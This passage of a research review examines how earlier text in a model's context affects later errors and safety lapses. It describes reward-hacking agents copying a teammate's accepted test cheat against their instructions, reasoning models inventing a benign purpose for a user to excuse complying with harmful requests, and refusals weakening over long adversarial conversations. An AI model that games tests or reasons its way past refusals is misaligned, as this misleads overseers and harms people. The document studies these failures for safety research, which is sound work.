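*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) suggests that this distinction can reverse the result. When a model had made a losing move on its own, it was less likely to repeat the move if the record still showed it than if the researchers had deleted it. Deleting the move left the model likely to choose it again, since it already tended to make that choice. Planted errors are often moves that the model would not have made, so they mostly measure how much a record can lead it into new mistakes. They may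 overstate the harm from a model's natural errors, especially when the record also shows that the attempt failed.

### Errors that rise after a clean record

A running total combines several skills. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested three of them separately in one 400-step task. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, received a series of records, each with a short code and two numbers. It had to number each record, copy the code and add the two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers, including any mistakes, stayed in its context.

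Of the three skills, only duplicate recognition clearly got worse. The model never miscounted the records in 20 runs on each of two machines. Errors in copying and adding stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step on the first machine, although Serval could not rule out a modest increase. For duplicate recognition, the rate of first errors on the first machine rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model failed to recognize some repeated codes it had last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier. It also reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards.

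Serval then counted only steps where the model had made no earlier error of any kind. Duplicate errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on one machine and from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414 on the other. Self-conditioning can't explain this rise, because the model had no earlier errors to copy. More likely causes are the length of the record, the number of codes to remember and the distance between repeats, which all grew together. But Serval chose this analysis after seeing the data, and the result depends on very few errors.

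In another experiment, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's own lines at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before each new record, the model returned to that count within two steps.

The model made no new errors here, although the result looks like strong self-conditioning. It still added one each time, and every line after the altered one would count as correct under the scoring that Sinha and colleagues used. An error can therefore persist without making new errors more likely. The same could happen with safety. A model that accepts a false claim about who the user is may keep acting on it while remaining as careful as before about everything else.

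Text the model didn't write could also make it miscount. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs on both machines, but it never miscounted without the block. The block had no clear effect on copying or adding. These results show that self-conditioning is only one cause of decline, and that how much it contributes may depend on the skill. They don't contradict the running-sum experiment, which directly compared equally long records. Serval tested one small model in detail with a very easy counter, and warns against applying the counter result to harder arithmetic.

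### False claims in long answers

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar pattern in factual answers. It tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that were hard to answer in one step, such as whether a large number is prime. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No". When that answer was wrong, they then justified it with a false claim. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745.

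In a new session, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%. Many of these claims therefore seem to have been made to fit an answer the model had already given, rather than because it lacked the relevant knowledge. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because checking a claim is a different task from explaining an answer. The false claims also all supported an earlier wrong answer, so the test doesn't show that a wrong answer makes unrelated errors more likely.

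*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) estimated how much the share of unsupported claims rose between the start and end of longer answers from Qwen3, OLMo and Llama models. Another AI model, Claude, split the answers into single factual claims and searched the web to label each one as supported or unsupported. On one set of open-ended questions, the relative increase was 14% for the smallest Qwen3 model, which started with 63% of claims unsupported, and 153% for the largest, which started with 11%.

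Chakrabarti concludes that reliability gets worse with size, but this depends on measuring the rise in errors relative to a starting rate that falls as models grow. Multiplying the figures out gives an error rate that rises over an answer from roughly 63% to 72% for the smallest model and from roughly 11% to 28% for the largest. The largest model's error rate rose more, but it was still far more accurate at the end of an answer than the smallest was at the beginning. The biggest increase, about 23 percentage points, was in a mid-sized model with 4 billion parameters.

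To see whether one unsupported claim led to another, Chakrabarti compared the error rate just after an unsupported claim with the rate just after a supported one. The relative risk is the first rate divided by the second. Errors could also cluster because a topic is hard, so Chakrabarti repeated the analysis on answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported, after a supported claim | Unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Relative risk in mixed answers | Relative risk in all answers |
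|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 1.93 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 2.25 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 2.85 |

The two middle columns are for mixed answers. The relative risk rises with model size, mainly because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim, but the gap between those columns stays at 20 or 21 percentage points from 1.7 billion parameters upwards.

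Topic difficulty can still confound the comparison when every answer is mixed, meaning that it contains both supported and unsupported claims. Suppose half of a model's answers are on easy topics, where 20% of claims are unsupported, half are on hard topics, where 60% are, and no claim affects the next. An unsupported claim is more likely to come from a hard topic, so the next claim is unsupported 50% of the time, compared with 33% after a supported claim. The relative risk is 1.5 without any self-conditioning. If the answers are long, looking only at mixed ones would barely change this, because nearly all of them would be mixed. Difficulty can also vary within an answer, such as when a biography moves from a person's famous work to their schooling. And if a model invents an award, the year and category it gives will be separate unsupported claims about the same invention.

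### An intervention that uses a stronger model

Chakrabarti also tried to change the error rate directly. A larger model from the same family ran alongside the one being tested. For each possible next token x, the disagreement between them was

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the tested model's probability and p_O is the larger model's. Wherever the tested model gave unusually little weight to the token the larger one preferred, the software replaced its probabilities over a short stretch with

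q(x) ∝ p_M(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the average disagreement. The squared term makes a token less likely the further its disagreement is from that average, and λ sets the strength of this effect. The software adjusts ν to keep the average the same. The method is meant to reduce the spread of disagreement without simply moving the tested model towards the larger one's answers.

This lowered the share of unsupported claims after the first one by 35% to 74% across six models. In Qwen3-14B, for example, the share fell from 21.9% to 8.8%. The answers stayed about as long and made roughly as many claims. Widening the spread of disagreement had little effect or did slight harm in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so disturbing the probabilities alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

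The reduction is probably overstated, because Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, from about 20 answers each for the Qwen3 and OLMo models. Chakrabarti describes it as a ceiling, not a method ready for use. The reduction is also weak evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because the software kept intervening throughout the rest of the answer. It could have prevented a later error directly, even if the earlier one had no influence on it.

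A narrower version of the intervention was applied only between one unsupported claim and the next. It prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors, but it left the first unsupported claim in the text, so it did not test a corrected history. Chakrabarti also selected answers that already had two unsupported claims in a row, so any change in what the model wrote could only lower the error rate. In Qwen3-8B, the intervention prevented 33% of second errors at one of the two strengths tested and 39% at the other. But the table above shows that this model ordinarily followed an unsupported claim with a supported one about half the time, so simply letting it write the next claim again might have done as well.

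### Planting one false fact

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested this more directly. They had GPT-4o write short biographies, changed facts in the first sentence, such as a date of birth, and let the model write the rest. The planted errors had practically no effect on the accuracy of what followed. In the second sentence, 91.5% of claims were supported after the altered opening and 92.0% after the original. Across all the text after the first sentence, the share was 91.2% with the altered opening and 90.8% with the original.

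Errors in the unaltered biographies clustered slightly. The correlation between consecutive claims being unsupported was about 0.1, which Zhao and colleagues call weak. But when errors are rare, a weak correlation can correspond to a high relative risk. If 9% of claims are unsupported, a correlation of 0.1 means the next claim is unsupported roughly 18% of the time after an unsupported claim and 8% of the time after a supported one. That ratio is above 2, higher than any Chakrabarti found in mixed answers. The two studies therefore observed similar clustering but described it differently. The planted error suggests that much of the clustering isn't causal.

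Zhao and colleagues think accuracy falls with length mainly because the model runs out of facts it knows well. Accuracy fell more when GPT-4o kept writing about one subject than when it covered several. If they are right, part of the rise that Chakrabarti measured would happen without self-conditioning.

But a wrong date of birth is a mild test. Most of the altered sentence was still true, and nothing else in a biography depends much on the exact date. On the inference view, one small slip is also poor evidence that the writer is careless. Sinha and colleagues planted errors throughout a long record of the same task, which gives a model much more to copy. The two results are compatible if errors do a lot of harm only when they are repeated.

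### Removing the model's replies from real conversations

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations on subjects such as coding, maths and writing. They kept the user's messages but replaced every earlier assistant reply with a short placeholder. Four models then answered the next message with and without the earlier replies, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

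Removing the replies lowered quality only modestly. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the full text, and the answers were shorter and more focused. In separate tests where users revealed a maths problem over several turns, removing the model's earlier replies restored some of the accuracy lost by splitting it up. Huang and colleagues read the cases that improved and found that models had often carried an invented detail or a bad line of reasoning from one turn to the next.

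These comparisons remove good replies along with bad ones, and they shorten the conversation history. The team therefore ran another test on GPT-5.2 that kept the length fixed. An AI judge had found that 104 of 729 answers wrongly carried something over from earlier replies, such as a false fact or unsuitable code. For the 96 cases in the three most common categories, the team replaced the earlier replies with unrelated articles or code of the same length. The judge found the problem in none of the new answers.

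Length wasn't enough to produce these errors, but the drop from 96 to zero is less striking than it looks. With the earlier replies removed, the model had no false fact or old code to carry over. Huang and colleagues also retested only answers that the judge had flagged, and some of those would probably have passed on a second attempt anyway. A stronger test would correct the errors in the earlier replies, leave everything else unchanged, and include the answers that the judge hadn't flagged.

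### The same experiment for refusals

The running-sum experiment could be adapted to safety. Researchers would prepare long conversations with fixed user messages, including some requests the model should refuse. Every earlier reply would be acceptable in the corrected history, and the other versions would replace a chosen share of those replies with lapses of the same length. Each conversation would end with the same new harmful request, and researchers would measure how often the model refused it. Comparing short and long corrected histories would show the effect of length, while comparing the versions at one length would show the effect of the lapses.

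Refusals are harder to test than sums. They are usually short, so the acceptable replies would have to include safe help on the same subject to match the length of the lapses. The user's messages would have to make sense after either kind of reply, so the user could not build on what the model has conceded. The final request should be on a new subject, because otherwise the model might only repeat information already in the conversation, much as Serval's model kept counting from the wrong number.

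Another version could replace the lapses with harmless mistakes, such as wrong sums. Like garbled sentences, these mistakes should weaken refusals if unfamiliar text is the problem, but should barely weaken them if the inference view is correct.

A fair test on agents would have to undo the mistaken action as well as rewrite the text, because a mistake can change things outside the text. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents that had entered a wrong value while filling in a plan. In one version, they rewrote the record to show the right value but left the wrong one in the plan. The model that took over got 44% of the next few entries right, compared with 50% when the record still showed the mistake. With a truthful note about the error, it got 66% right, compared with 51% with a note that contained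 no information. Similarly, if an agent has already sent a private file, a record that shows it refusing is false.

A strong effect on sums might not carry over to harmful requests, which developers specifically train models to refuse. The leading models in *History Anchors* continued a harmful record only when told to stay consistent with it. But that record had just three harmful steps, while the running-sum models had up to 99 earlier answers to copy.

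## Does it matter that the text is the model's own?

Text can be a model's own because the model wrote it or because it appears in the model's turn of the conversation, as a prefill does. Usually both are true, but an experimenter can separate them. If neither matters, bad text earlier in the conversation does the same harm whoever wrote it and whichever turn it is in, and self-conditioning is one case of a more general effect.

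The four views differ on whether moving the model's words into the user's turn should matter. On the exposure-bias view it should, because example conversations seldom show an assistant correcting itself. It should also matter on the inference view, because the assistant's words are better evidence than the user's about what kind of speaker the assistant is. The shallow alignment view implies that the effect depends mainly on whether a reply is already under way. If users and length cause most drift, moving the words should change little.

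### The same mistake in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical mistakes in either the model's turn or the user's message and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. The mistakes were in arithmetic and reasoning, so the results concern accuracy, not safety. Tsui calls the gap between the two placements the self-correction blind spot:

B = 1 − P(right answer | mistake in the model's turn) / P(right answer | mistake in the user's turn)

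B is 0 if the model does equally well in both cases and 1 if it never recovers from a mistake in its own turn. Tsui also sets B to 0 if the model never succeeds when the mistake is in the user's turn. Tsui divides by the success rate on the user's mistakes to allow for problems that the model can't solve at all. Across 14 open models that answer without lengthy reasoning, B averaged 64.5%.

| Planted mistakes | Right answer, mistake in user's turn | Right answer, mistake in model's turn | Same, with "Wait" added |
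|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths, with mistakes from real model output | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The last column shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake in the model's turn. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could usually correct the mistake but did not start to on their own. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

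The figure was much smaller for mistakes that models had made naturally. Tsui took errors that three small models had left uncorrected in their own answers and showed each model its errors in a user message, as if someone else had made them. The models then reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. This share isn't a lower estimate of B, which would be 100% here by construction because Tsui chose only errors that the models had failed to correct. It may also slightly overstate the effect of placement, since a second attempt might have fixed a few of the errors anyway.

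The experiment also can't show whether authorship matters. The tested models had not written the planted mistakes, and moving a mistake to the user's message both attributed it to another speaker and let the model begin a new reply. In Tsui's simplest example, the model's turn already contains a complete wrong answer, and the model just ends its turn there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these factors and limits the claim to the role a text has in the conversation.

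### Why models leave their own turn uncorrected

Tsui's explanation is that training examples rarely show corrections. In five widely used sets of example conversations, the median example contained none of a list of words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", and the 95th percentile was one. Two sets of examples written by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170 of these words, though part of the difference is because reasoning examples are much longer.

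A training experiment gives better evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that contained mistakes and corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The blind spot is measured as a ratio, so it can also shrink when a model gets worse at correcting users. On school maths, the model's success rate after a user's mistake did fall, from 65.2% to 55.6%, but its success rate after a mistake in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement. More than 98% of the training examples were not about maths, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

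The exposure-bias view predicts this result, which is some of the best evidence for it. Reasoning models, whose training includes many corrections, had a small or even negative blind spot. That may also help explain why Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models resisted a record full of errors when they reasoned first. The shallow alignment view can also explain part of the result, since a new turn lets the model begin a new reply, and "Wait" does something similar partway through one.

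Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models by comparing their activations in the two placements:

d = average of (h_model − h_user)

Here h_model and h_user are the activations at the last token of the mistake when the mistake is in the model's turn and the user's turn, respectively. Subtracting a multiple of d from Llama's activations while it read a mistake in its own turn raised its success on school maths from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" helped a great deal but barely moved the activations along d, so there seem to be at least two ways to trigger a correction.

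The more ambitious mathematical account in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) does not hold up. It attributes the blind spot to ρ, which measures how much a model's processing amplifies a small disturbance, and places the blind spot where ρ is at least 1. For a word like "Wait" to help, its effect must exceed (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But that threshold is zero or negative whenever ρ is at least 1, so almost any word should remove the blind spot wherever it occurs. The proof also treats a mistake in the user's turn as fixed text and one in the model's turn as an internal disturbance, whereas Tsui inserted both as text.

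### Separating the writer from the turn

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) varied both who actually wrote a piece of work and whose turn it appeared in. They asked ten models to rate the correctness of code or the risk of actions such as leaking confidential documents. These tasks are closer to safety than arithmetic is, but they test how a model judges a lapse rather than whether it lapses again.

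Models were most lenient when they had written the work and it also appeared in their own turn. A test on code measured how likely a model was to rate a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one. The likelihood was 99% when the model's own patches appeared in a user message, 92% when the patch was in its previous turn, and 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single turn. With another model's patches, it stayed at 99% even in the rating model's own turn. Simply telling a model that it had written something made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale.

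So actual authorship can matter, perhaps because models recognise their own writing. The greater certainty that Asvin G. and Lindsey found in models continuing their own text also suggests this. But in a set of risky computer tasks, some models were more lenient towards actions that appeared in their own turn but that they had not chosen. This leniency, unlike Tsui's blind spot, did not consistently shrink when Khullar and colleagues gave a model more room to reason.

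Khullar and colleagues asked models for a judgment, while Tsui tested whether a model would interrupt itself without being asked. A model may therefore fail to correct a mistake planted in its own turn, even though it would call the same text wrong if asked.

There is little direct evidence that a model checks its work better in a fresh session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors in 30 documents and programs. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference is not reliable. A second review in the original session did worse, at 21.7%. Because the errors were planted, the test may also have missed any leniency a model shows toward mistakes it made itself.

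### Relabelling and hiding the model's replies

Evidence from harmful conversations suggests the opposite. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) studied five conversations in which a user had gradually led a model to an unsafe reply. They used Llama 3 8B and a version of it with extra protection against harmful requests. They trained classifiers on the models' activations to distinguish harmful from acceptable exchanges, then applied them to the tokens of the final unsafe reply. They kept that reply the same and varied the text before it.

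With the whole conversation in context, the models' activations mostly resembled those for acceptable text. Bullwinkel and colleagues then put the entire history in one user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's. The results were nearly identical, and the models generally still gave an unsafe answer. Hiding the earlier replies from the final one made the classifier rate the final reply as more harmful in some conversations, but had much less effect in others. Replacing the history with a direct harmful request raised the rating every time.

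These results favour the view that users' messages cause most of the weakening. They also count somewhat against the inference view, on which a reply should have more effect as the assistant's own words than as part of a user's message. But most of the earlier replies in such conversations are acceptable on their own, so they give little evidence of whether the assistant is permissive. A history full of clear lapses would test the inference view more fairly. The results also come from only five conversations with two versions of one small model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that the classifiers may have detected something other than harmfulness.

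Experiments on accuracy have found similarly mixed effects from removing replies. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the earlier replies of five models with a neutral acknowledgement and kept the user's messages. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful work. Making the replacements as long as the original replies made almost no difference to the gain.

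Text the model did not write can also produce such effects. When Huang and colleagues removed replies from real conversations, quality fell modestly, but those replies came from the dataset, not from the models under test. When the team used each model's own replies instead, removing them often did not lower quality.

### Copying a teammate

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents pick up cheating from a shared record. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so an honest solution could not pass every test. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent that cheated was therefore disobeying its instructions, which is closer to safety drift than an arithmetic mistake is, but the experiments did not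 measure whether agents refused harmful requests.

A lapse can spread even when it isn't presented as the model's own. In teams of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Vaid then showed agents the same accepted cheat under different labels. All 84 agents copied it when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 did when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt.

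The comparison tests the effect of the label more than the effect of who actually wrote the text, though. The cheats that Vaid took from earlier runs were written by other copies of the same model, so the "teammate" wrote just as the agent would have. In another comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that an agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one that the experimenters had written. Familiar writing may make copying more likely, or the experimenters' versions may have been less convincing for some other reason.

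Agents cheated much more when the record implied that cheating was permitted. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. This suggests a broader form of the inference view, in which a model infers from the record what its surroundings tolerate as well as what kind of speaker it is. But an agent can also learn from a cheat how to pass an otherwise impossible test, which could explain why many copied one that the system had rejected.

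The effect also carried over to a second problem that started with an empty record. On that problem, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. Most of the first group had probably cheated on the first problem too, so the experiment can't show whether the teammate's example or the agent's own earlier cheating caused the difference. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank, with rates of 39% and 32%.

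Susceptibility varies greatly between models, as it did among those that took over another agent's drifting record. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

### Correcting and copying

These findings fit together if correcting a lapse and copying one are separate processes. To correct a lapse, a model has to stop partway through what it is writing or retract what it has written. Whether it does so seems to depend on whose turn the lapse is in and, at least when the model is asked to judge the lapse, on who wrote it. Copying requires only an example in the record, and a teammate's example works at least as well as the model's own. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) gives a possible mechanism for copying. It attributes agents' imitation of their earlier replies to attention that tracks those replies position by position,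 and reports that training can reduce this without greatly changing the total attention the replies receive.

As an invented example, suppose a model has a 5% chance of starting a lapse after each safe stretch of text, whether the earlier text is its own or someone else's. If it has a 60% chance of recovering after each stretch in a lapse, it will spend about 5/(5 + 60), or 8%, of a long output in lapses. If it corrects its own text less readily and that chance is 20%, the share rises to 5/(5 + 20), or 20%. The model would then spend far more of the output in lapses even though it was no more likely to start one.

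The separation between these processes remains a hypothesis, because the evidence for each comes from different models and tasks. If copying doesn't depend on who wrote the text, tests with planted lapses fairly measure how earlier lapses lead to new ones. But if models are more lenient towards lapses they wrote themselves, the same tests may overestimate how often a model recovers in ordinary use.

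Researchers could measure both in one experiment by taking lapses by the tested model and by another model, and placing each in either the assistant's turn or the user's. They would then check whether the tested model retracts the lapse and whether it refuses a new harmful request on another subject.

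## Does safety weaken in long outputs that nobody has tampered with?

Models' replies become less safe in long conversations even when nobody has planted or edited any text. But when a model reasons before answering a harmful request, much of the failure seems to be already present when it writes its first word. Self-conditioning can make a second lapse more likely, but it can't explain the first. Nearly all of this evidence concerns harmful requests rather than accuracy.

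### Conversations with a user who keeps asking

Salmani and Lewis found the decline with every combination of model and request they tried. One request was for specialised medical advice and the other was for dangerous information about weapons.

| Model and request | Safe first replies | Safe sixth replies | Safe fifty-first replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
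| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The sixth-reply figures come from branching conversations. The assistant wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two responses to each of those, and both sides continued this way until there were 2,048 conversations with six assistant replies each. The team did this ten times for each model and request. Longer conversations would have produced too many branches, so the team instead sampled 2,500 unbranched ones per model and request.

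The starting figures are the least precise. Each set of branches has only two first replies, so each row of the table has only 20. A model that gave 20 safe replies out of 20 could have a true rate of safe replies as low as about 86%. The later falls are much too large for this imprecision to matter.

Safety began to fall at around the second reply, then fell more slowly. By about the twentieth reply, the classifier rated roughly half or more of the user's messages safe, yet the assistant's replies kept getting worse. Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message was the best predictor of how far a model had moved from its usual character. If the same were true of refusals, milder messages should have brought back some safe replies.

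This is still only weak evidence of self-conditioning, because the user's earlier requests stayed in the conversation and the milder messages may have served the same aim. Every exchange also concerned that aim, so the results can't show whether a lapse on one subject weakens refusals on another.

The measurements depend on a single automated judge, Llama Guard 4. Salmani and Lewis warn that increasingly adversarial content may influence a judge that reads the whole conversation, which could make similar replies look worse later on. They call a comparison with scores for each turn alone an initial check, and leave other judges and human raters to future work.

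Using the same model on both sides also makes the results harder to interpret, because the simulated user may drift over a long conversation too. Its messages may have become milder because it was no longer keeping to its role, or because the assistant was already complying with its requests.

### Two explanations that fit the same averages

The averages reveal little about the cause of the decline, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that Llama follows a safe reply with an unsafe one 18% of the time, and an unsafe reply with a safe one 5% of the time. If its first reply is always safe, 43% of its sixth replies and 22% of its fifty-first replies will be safe, which match the figures for the medical request. In this hypothetical model, length and pressure have no effect, and safety declines only because Llama sometimes gives an unsafe reply and then usually continues to give unsafe ones.

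But a model whose own text had no effect could produce the same averages if the user's accumulated messages gradually raised its lapse rate. In the invented model, which has a fixed tendency to stay in a lapse, the decline would level off by about the twentieth reply. Salmani and Lewis saw a further fall near the end of the conversations they plotted, so something else was probably at work as well.

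The branching conversations could separate the causes much better. At each assistant turn, the model wrote two replies to an identical history, and sometimes one must have been safe and the other unsafe. Comparing the model's later replies in those two branches would show the effect of a natural lapse. That effect would include any influence from the user responding differently to the two replies, but the comparison would still be stronger evidence than a decline in the average. Salmani and Lewis published averages by depth and are withholding the conversation logs to limit misuse, so other researchers would have to run the experiment again.

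### What companies report about long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new set of difficult long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. The company estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. In tests about self-harm and suicide, an October version of GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor, and its safety declined less as conversations got longer.

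In May 2026, OpenAI reported further gains in long conversations where the risk became clear gradually. Safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The company did not give the starting rates, but since a rate can't exceed 100%, the earlier system must have responded safely in at most two thirds of the suicide and self-harm cases. That may still be consistent with the 95% figure, because the tests differed and the later one focused on requests whose meaning depended on earlier messages.

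These results show that training can make long conversations safer. They are weaker evidence of why safety weakened, because a model could have missed the significance of an earlier message or copied its own earlier lapse, and these are different causes. In July 2026, OpenAI found that models trained to remember instructions stayed aligned for longer, which also points to a cause other than self-conditioning.

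Companies also test longer conversations before they release a model. Anthropic does so because a model's behaviour sometimes changes as a user shares more context. The results appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model:

- Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns, although it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.
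- Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns, but that its replies were longer and more detailed than was desirable in some conversations about reducing harm.

OpenAI similarly reports that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. All of these results compare one model with another. Two models can score equally well over several turns even if both become less safe as the conversation goes on.

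### Users who aren't trying to cause a lapse

Most people who have long conversations with a model don't have a harmful aim. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 80 older adults who talked at home with a voice assistant based on GPT-4o. Each session followed a protocol for supporting memory, mood, exercise or social life. The team measured how often the assistant departed from the protocol, for instance by giving advice the session did not allow. This tests whether a model keeps to its instructions, and most departures from a protocol would not be dangerous.

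About 10.5% of the assistant's 4,338 turns departed from the protocol. In five of the six types of session, departures were less common early on and peaked later. The change was largest in sessions on physical wellness, where the rate rose from 3% in the first tenth of the session to 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through.

No one was pressing the assistant to misbehave, so a persistent adversary can't explain this. Length isn't a good explanation either, because sessions in which people explored their past were among the longest, at about seven minutes, yet had the lowest estimated rate of departures, 0.4%, compared with 12.7% for physical wellness. The later stages of a wellness session may involve tasks that are harder to do within the rules, such as making a plan without giving medical advice.

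Viranda and colleagues treat these results as exploratory. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, labelled the turns, and its labels for departures were less reliable than its other labels. The team did not statistically test the pattern over time. They also grouped turns by position in the session and did not compare what followed a departure with what followed an acceptable turn, so the study does not test for self-conditioning. It is still useful evidence that drift can occur with ordinary users.

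### Models that reason their way past a refusal

Reasoning protected Qwen3 models from the effects of a record full of wrong sums, but it can also lead a model to comply with a harmful request. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open models that had learned to reason at length about mathematics, science or code. One model received a request about stealing customers' card details. Its reasoning included a statement that this was a serious crime, followed by speculation that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested that. The model then answered.

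On 313 harmful requests, the reasoning models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, while the models they were made from did so less than 5% of the time. The threshold for a harmful answer was fairly low, at 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5, so some of those answers may have been only mildly harmful. In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the model had first reasoned its way out of refusing. In more than 85% of those cases, it had recognised that the request was harmful or illegal.

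To find out what these sentences did, Yong and Bach looked inside a model called s1.1-7B for two directions in its activations, one associated with complying and the other with seeing a request as harmful. They then ran a test on 102 examples:

1. They stopped the model after a sentence that excused the request.
2. They had it rewrite that sentence until the new version no longer contained an excuse, leaving everything before it unchanged.
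3. They compared how far the original and the new sentence moved the model along each direction.

The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived harmfulness score by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed these scores by only −0.2 and 0.1, respectively.

This is close to the corrected-history experiment that the safety question needs, because the model wrote both versions and they differed in one sentence. But the experiment measured the model's internal state at the end of that sentence, not its final answer. A sentence suggesting an innocent purpose would probably make the request look more innocent at that point, and the effect might fade.

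A second experiment suggests that the effect influences the model's answer. Without intervention, the model usually followed an excuse with an outline of how to carry out the request. When the researchers shifted its activations back towards representing the request as harmful, it refused more often, and stronger shifts led to more refusals. A more direct test would let the model continue from both versions of the sentence and compare the answers.

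The excuse works much like the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. The model can't observe the user's purpose, and its own guess about that purpose adds no information. After writing "maybe the user is a researcher" in its reasoning, a model should be as suspicious as it was before, but it seems to treat the guess as evidence. This is the inference view applied to the user rather than to the speaker.

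However, the excuses can't be the whole cause. When Yong and Bach measured compliance at the last token of the request, before s1.1-7B had written anything, the score was already strongly positive. In the model that s1.1-7B was trained from, the score was strongly negative. Training on reasoning had made the model inclined to comply from the start, and the excuses then made it more so.

s1.1-7B had learned to reason from about 1,000 examples in science and mathematics. Yong and Bach repeated that training with only 50 extra examples of careful reasoning about safety, and the new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests without losing ability on two reasoning tests. It still made excuses in about 37% of the cases where its output was safe, but the training had made it less compliant in general, so an excuse was less likely to lead to a harmful answer.

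### A collapse at the first word

If refusal wore away gradually as a model reasoned, its internal signs should fade over hundreds or thousands of tokens. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a sudden drop instead. They compared three reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with ordinary chat models from related families, using a measure of refusal at each token t:

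S_t = (1/L) × Σ_l (h_{l,t} · v_l)

Here L is the number of layers, h_{l,t} is the activation at layer l, and v_l is the direction associated with refusal at that layer. While the reasoning model and the chat model read a harmful request, their scores stayed fairly close. At the first token of the reply, the reasoning model's score fell sharply while the chat model's stayed high.

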